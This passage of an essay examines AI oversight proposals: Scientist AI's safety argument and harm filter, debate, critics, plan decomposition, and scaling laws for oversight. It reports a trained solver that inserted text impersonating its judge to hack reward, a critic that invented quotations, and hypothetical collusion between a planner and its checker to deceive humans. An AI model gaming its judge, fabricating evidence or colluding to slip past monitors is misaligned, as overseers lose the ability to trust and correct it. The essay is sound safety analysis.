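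Their own example shows the limits of this protection. A marker moves left or right along a line, and published predictions affect which way it goes. A consequence-invariant predictor can't steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally strongly towards −5. But it could steer the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, and it is hard to identify the mirror image of a real event such as a dam bursting.

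Scientist AI could also account for the effect of people reading its forecasts, which the counterfactual oracle does not do. Bengio and colleagues want a published forecast to be one that the predictor would still give after accounting for that effect. In the company example, that forecast would be 10.5. Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if published. For example, a bank might fail if it is forecast to fail and survive if it is forecast to survive. Ordinary software outside the predictor would then choose which forecast to publish, using rules that people can inspect.

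### The safety argument

Even training that never rewards harm might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, even with a filter that blocks risky answers. They group all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal probabilities, and prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

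Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that *C* and *R* are small. The case for a small *C* is that training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors, and for a small *R* that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 people, the predictor might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making them all would be 10^−20,000.

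The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause. If the predictor had learned to trust anything written in a warm, professional tone, this one fault could produce all 10,000 mistakes. The chance of disaster would then roughly equal the chance of learning that fault, which could be far higher than 10^−20,000. The paper recognises that *R* could be much larger if the relevant errors tend to occur together, and says that nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly in practice. Experiments could show that a claimed value of *R* is too low, but could not by themselves establish that *R* is low enough.

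The argument also leaves out a good deal:

- harm from honest mistakes, when the predictor lacks data or computing power
- misuse by people who want to do harm
- questions designed to trick the predictor
- deliberately biased data or starting assumptions
- agents built around the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That claim is too confident, because the paper reports no experiments and nobody has measured the two main quantities in its argument. Even if the argument is right, it covers only the danger that the predictor itself has hidden goals.

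### Does asking for plans bring the agent back?

Someone could use an honest predictor as the `predict` function in Karnofsky's program. Tallinn worried about that function, so a trustworthy version would be an improvement. But the program would still search for plans that achieve a goal. If Bensinger is right that most plans for very ambitious goals are lethal, an honest predictor could help the program find a lethal one.

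Bengio and colleagues concede much of this in the 2025 proposal. They write that if people ask Scientist AI for plans, the dangers of goal-seeking could return even without a formal reward. Picking the plans most likely to succeed may have much the same effect as training an AI to succeed. The search for plans may also find loopholes in the safety rules. A user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, having other software do it, and feeding the results back in.

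A search also makes the predictor's mistakes more dangerous, because a program that tries enough harmful plans will find some that the predictor wrongly passes. This can happen without any hidden goal, so the safety argument does not cover it.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose keeping the predictor separate from whatever acts. Software outside the predictor can search databases or run code, following goals and rules that people can read. The predictor may use the results to answer the current question more accurately, but it must not learn from the effects of its own actions. They accept that the whole system may then be an agent, and they leave its safety to later work. The separation would at least let people see the system's goal, which they can't do if it is hidden inside a neural network. It would not help them understand a superhuman plan that the system finds.

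### Judging plans that others have written

A more promising use of such a predictor is to estimate the harm that someone else's plan would cause. The predictor doesn't search for anything, and its training doesn't reward it for getting the plan accepted or rejected. LawZero promotes this use as a way to monitor other AI systems and block their harmful actions.

The filter in the 2026 paper compares the odds of harm with and without the proposed action:

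increase in risk = log(odds of harm if people go ahead) − log(odds of harm if they don't)

Suppose the wells across the border have a 1% chance of drying up without the dam and a 5% chance if the province builds it. Building the dam raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:19, a factor of about 5.2. If the province has decided to reject any plan that more than doubles the odds, the filter rejects this one.

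A reviewer could also use the distinction between claims and facts to test the report that comes with a plan. The reviewer could ask how likely an engineer who read the report would be to believe the wells are safe, and how likely the wells are to actually be safe. If the answers are 95% and 60%, the report is probably misleading, whether or not anyone intended it to be.

People still have to say which harm the predictor should look for, and it has to interpret their words as they meant them. Bengio and colleagues also say in the 2025 proposal that the predictor must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. Otherwise, that AI might find plans with dangers the predictor can't foresee. Rejecting a plan can also be risky, since towns may run out of water while the province waits for a better one.

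Small risks can add up too. Fifty plans that each raise the odds of the same disaster by 10% would all pass the filter. If the province approved them all, together they would multiply the odds by about 117, turning a 1% chance of disaster into a 54% chance. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a total risk budget, with each approved plan using up part of it.

The first version of this filter would probably lack the protection described in the safety argument. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to start by adapting an existing language model, because training a new kind of predictor from scratch would take longer. That model would already have learned to imitate people, and probably to win their approval.

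## Can other AI systems make up for what the reviewer cannot see?

A reviewer can also get help from language models like the one that wrote the plan. Two models can debate the plan, one can search it for flaws, or several can help people split it into parts small enough to check. Researchers call these methods scalable oversight because they hope the methods will keep working as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

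Suppose a health ministry asks a plan-only AI how to protect the country from a new strain of influenza. The AI returns a 600-page plan for a vaccine programme, covering the vaccine, its manufacture and delivery, the order in which people receive it, and a publicity campaign. Nobody at the ministry can judge all of it.

### Two systems argue and a person judges

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each does better by exposing the other's mistakes.

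At the ministry, one system would argue for the vaccine programme and the other against it. Suppose the first claims that the vaccine is safe in pregnancy, and the second replies that the trial excluded pregnant women. The first must then drop the claim or cite a page of the trial report that shows they were included, so the judge reads one page instead of 600.

Debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. If the case for the programme rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for four levels, there are 10,000 facts at the bottom. An opponent who attacks the weakest claim at each level takes the judge to one of those facts in four steps. Irving and colleagues described this advantage using complexity theory. A judge who can only do quick calculations can check answers to NP problems unaided. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem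 in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes working out who would win many kinds of game, and an earlier commenter compared checking a possible takeover plan to doing this.

All of this assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. This fails if a debater can give an argument with 200 plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and the opponent can't identify the wrong one. The opponent may detect that the conclusion is false, but it has to attack a particular step, and a randomly chosen step will be sound 199 times out of 200. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites recent theoretical work on the conditions under which debate can still succeed against such arguments, so the problem may be partly solvable.

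The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, avoided the problem. It used pictures of handwritten digits and a judge program that saw only a few pixels of each. Two agents argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. This raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four. But the agents could reveal only real pixels, whereas a debater arguing about vaccines can make things up.

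### What people gain from watching a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments that followed. Very short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. Longer ones did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the text. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the same year that debate did not consistently help when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

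Carro and colleagues' own study had 507 participants and covered ten scientific or technological topics that most people know little about. In one example, the participant had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or encouraged exploratory research. About half the participants began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for the true statement and the other for the false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. In a comparison group, a single copy argued for either the true statement or the false one.

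| What the participants had | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single adviser made people more confident but no more accurate. A reviewer who has only the planner's own report may face the same problem, since that report also contains one system's case for one answer.

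Debate produced a modest but statistically significant gain. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 people were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. But 92 people tossing coins would get at least 53 answers right about 9% of the time. So the study shows that debate corrected mistaken beliefs, but it shows less clearly that debate made individual judges better than guessing. The votes did better, although a further discussion among the participants added nothing.

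Judges' confidence was also somewhat informative. Participants who judged a debate alone or before a group discussion gave correct answers 61.3% of the time, rising to 75% for answers given with at least 85% confidence. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had argued that debate can be useful even when it can't settle a question, if judges know when they are unsure. A ministry could act on the confident verdicts and investigate the rest, but a quarter of the verdicts at that confidence level were wrong.

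Debate helped AI judges much less reliably. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The stronger AI judges probably knew most of the facts already.

They also found evidence against the assumption that lies are hard to defend. They instructed some AI judges to start from true beliefs and others from false ones, showed them a debate, and had them discuss it. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The instructions may have made the mistaken judges unusually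 unlikely to change their answers, so this is weak evidence about debate itself, but better evidence that a panel of identical judges is a poor safeguard.

### One system looks for flaws

A critic has a simpler job than a debater. It reads the vaccine plan and reports, for example, that a regional warehouse loses power for six hours a week, which would spoil doses that must stay frozen. An official can call the warehouse to check. The method works only if the critic finds the flaws that matter and the reviewer can tell real flaws from invented ones. Christiano's experience with the contest for hidden malicious code supports the second condition, at least for code.

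Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a critic of this kind at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is like RLHF except that an AI does the rating. The team trained one model to play two roles, solving hard mathematics problems and criticising the solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. If *r* is the share of votes that accepted the answer, then

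solver's reward = *r*, critic's reward = 1 − *r*

apart from some penalties for length and format. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in this training.

| How they trained the solver | Best accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Weaker judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The gain of two percentage points is small, but the critic's effect during further training is more important. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training nearly every solution contained them. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its best. This stability would be valuable to people training an AI to write vaccine programmes, because they would have no answer key to help them decide when to stop.

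The critic was less impressive. It had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded anything, because conceding earned less reward. Without a word limit it won almost every time by writing at length, so the team restricted it to between 50 and 150 words. When the team made the judge even weaker, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's decisions. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead systems to exploit the judge unless developers limit what the systems can do.

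The earlier formula for the odds of harm can be used to calculate how a bluffing critic affects review. Suppose the critic objects to every plan, citing a real flaw in 80% of harmful plans and an invented one in every other plan. If the reviewer believes 90% of real flaws and 20% of invented ones, the reviewer rejects 76% of harmful plans and 20% of harmless ones, and the odds of harm after approval fall to 0.3 times what they were. If the reviewer can't tell real flaws from invented ones and believes half of all objections, the reviewer rejects half of the harmful plans and half of the harmless ones, so the odds of harm don't change.

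The critic also has to know more than the person it is helping. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which Kenton and colleagues also report. This condition is probably easy to meet when a human is judging a technical plan, but it is harder to meet for questions such as how a frightened public will react to compulsory vaccination.

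### Splitting the plan into parts

The ministry could also divide the plan among groups, with one checking the trial data, for example, another the factories and another the refrigerated lorries. Each group would have an AI assistant that could split its part further. This is the idea behind iterated amplification, in which people answer a large question by giving smaller ones to AI helpers and combining the results. According to *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, Ngo regards debate as one kind of iterated amplification. A debate also splits a plan, in effect, but examines only the part that the debaters dispute.

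Decomposition can catch a serious problem only if it is visible in at least one part of the plan. Often it is, for example when a factory can't make enough doses. But suppose the vaccine is safe, the schedule is achievable, and the staffing plan correctly counts the nurses available. Each group would be right to approve its own part, yet the schedule may take those nurses away from measles clinics for six months, and children may die of measles as a result.

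Reviewers can also check combinations of parts, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A plan with 20 parts has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Somebody has to decide which combinations to check and where to divide the plan. If the planner divides it, the two halves of a problem may go to different reviewers.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a similar method, in which two AI consultants resolved their disagreements one step at a time instead of debating, and the judge checked the agreement they reached. With one pair of consultants, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Weak judges apparently found it easier to follow an agreement than to assess a sophisticated argument. However, an agreement reassures the judge even when both consultants are wrong.

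### What happens as the gap grows

Most of these experiments test one overseer against one level of ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how success changes as the overseen system becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent this. Each model got a separate Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each role:

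chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

They then compared these ratings with a measure of general ability, based on which chatbot answers people prefer. This let them estimate how an overseer would do against a system that scores 400 points higher on that measure. In an ordinary contest, a 400-point gap means the stronger player wins about ten times as often as the weaker one.

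| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | What settles who won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AIs argue | 51.7% | An answer key |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% | The assigned roles |
| Backdoor code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% | A test that triggers it |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% | Another AI that narrates the story |

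The estimate for debate is barely better than guessing, even though it is far higher than the others, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap widens, and in debate it approaches 50%.

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose overseers in a game have a 400-point advantage over equally capable opponents. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds about 76% of the time, and both succeed about 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, all four succeed about 52% of the time. So intermediate overseers can help, but adding more eventually lowers the chance of success.

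The exact percentages deserve little weight because Engels and colleagues instructed the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and extrapolated from simple games. In the code game, more capable models produced more working backdoors but did not hide them any better, which is mildly encouraging. The general pattern seems more reliable. An AI overseer may still fail against a much stronger system, and its success depends heavily on whether the task makes it easier to find a problem or to hide one.

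### Questions with answers and plans with futures

Researchers usually test these methods by "sandwiching", in which better-informed experts mark people's answers. An early example is *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). Participants who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant did alone, and better than they had done without it.

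Like the experiments on unaided reviewers, these tests depend on somebody knowing the answer. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key, and Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. The wargame comes closest to a plan whose effects lie in the future, but its outcome was a narrative generated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The results should carry over fairly well to the parts of a plan that concern existing facts. For example, a debate can lead the ministry to the page that shows whether the vaccine trial included pregnant women. There is no such page for a prediction, such as whether the publicity campaign will make people distrust other vaccines in ten years. A debate can bring out relevant evidence, such as what happened after earlier campaigns, but the judge still has to decide what that evidence implies about this one. *(When)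 Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) draws a similar contrast. When the question is how to solve a system of equations, the judge can easily tell who won, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. It is much less obvious that the most convincing answer is the most accurate when the question is which of two immigration policies to choose.

Kenton and colleagues also expect that, when there is no objective answer, judges will find it harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible arguments. Researchers could partly test this on old public-health programmes whose results they know but the judges don't. That would be much more informative than another mathematics test, but it would only measure performance on plans that people had already thought of and tried.

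### Can an AI tell people what to ask?

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth doubts that people could train another AI to suggest the questions that the user in the fusion generator example forgot to ask, because they couldn't judge its suggestions.

He imagines a medieval lord at war with someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord sees a man pour water through a heap of dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone. One AI warns that the powder will explode. Another claims that the man is performing a ceremony that lets the enemy see the castle from afar. However long they debate, the lord would need far more background knowledge to tell which is right. He could make some powder and test it, but he would then be mixing explosives on instructions from an AI that may be hostile.

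Wentworth thinks the same difficulty affects the choice of adviser. People who know little about software can't easily tell good engineers from bad ones, so they can't easily replace a bad adviser with a better one. Acting on malicious advice even once may also do damage that leaves no chance to correct the mistake.

This objection is strong against relying on the helper's *answers* but weaker against asking it for *questions*, because people can often see that a question matters even when they can't answer it. Wentworth's user would have immediately understood "Can someone turn this into a bomb?" and could have delayed publication while physicists investigated. The helper doesn't have to be right very often to be worth having, since a false alarm wastes some time but a useful question may prevent a disaster.

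The helper does have to be selective, though. If it raises 5,000 questions about the vaccine programme, the ministry is back to reading everything. If trainers reward the questions that reviewers find most impressive, the helper may learn to ask dramatic questions instead of important ones. It would be better to reward questions that turned out to matter in past projects, but that feedback can be very slow. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people took decades to become clear. The lord's case remains the hardest, because "Could the powder explode?" would mean little to somebody who had never seen an explosion.

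### Could the checker side with the planner?

The helpers discussed so far were mistaken or opportunistic, but they worked separately. Yudkowsky argues in point 35 of his list on MIRI's website that sufficiently capable systems would cooperate with each other. In his example, one AI designs nanotechnology and secretly wants staples, while another checks the design and secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, both do better by deceiving the humans. Or the designer could hide a new AI in its plan, built so that a superhuman checker can see it will divide the universe between them.

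Making debate zero-sum doesn't fully rule out a deal between the AI systems. In Kenton and colleagues' training, the solver and critic can't both gain from the judge's votes, because their shares always add up to 1. But the systems Yudkowsky describes are bargaining over something outside the game, which they might value far more than winning.

*cooperation with and between agis* (2022) argues that many different AIs might restrain each other, as the branches of government do under the American constitution, and still act towards people like a single unchecked government. Karnofsky is more hopeful in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, suggesting that AIs might usefully criticise and supervise each other even if none of them would be safe alone.

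Yudkowsky's argument requires a checker that can verify the planner's commitment, which he says excludes human-level intelligences. So it gives little reason to reject helpers that are roughly as capable as people, and those could catch many flaws before anyone builds the systems he fears. Cruder cooperation may be possible earlier, for example if two copies of one model recognise each other's style and judge each other leniently. The experiments here don't rule this out. Carro and colleagues used copies of one model as debaters, Kenton and colleagues trained a single model in both roles, and Engels and colleagues explicitly left cooperation between debaters out of their study.

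### Where the trust goes

None of these methods removes the need to trust an AI. In a debate, the ministry can distrust both sides, but it has to trust that one will expose the other. With a critic, it has to trust that the critic's silence means there was nothing serious to report, and with decomposition, it has to trust whoever divided the plan.

Moving trust from the planner to another AI system can still be worthwhile. Checking whether a warehouse can keep vaccines frozen requires much narrower abilities and less freedom than planning a vaccine programme. The ministry could use an older or more limited model for the check, test it on thousands of known faults, and look at its record. This is easier than establishing that the planner is honest about everything. Separating the planner from a predictor such as Scientist AI, which is supposed to have no stake in the decision, is attractive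 for the same reason.

The gain is largest when the helper gives people something they can verify. If a critic reports that "the warehouse loses power on Tuesdays", an official can check, so the critic needs very little trust. But people who are given a safety score of 94 out of 100 must trust the critic nearly as much as they would have to trust the planner. Some flaws in a superhuman plan may be impossible to explain in terms that people can check, leaving them with only the score.

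A helper is also less useful if it fails in the same cases as the planner. Checkers that share a blind spot will all pass the same harmful plans, just as human reviewers would if they all lacked the same fact. If 5% of harmful plans exploit that blind spot, or involve cooperation between the checkers and the planner, the checkers will miss at least 5% of harmful plans, however many checkers the ministry adds. Ten copies of the planner's own model could easily be a worse check than two unrelated models and an engineer who visits the warehouse.
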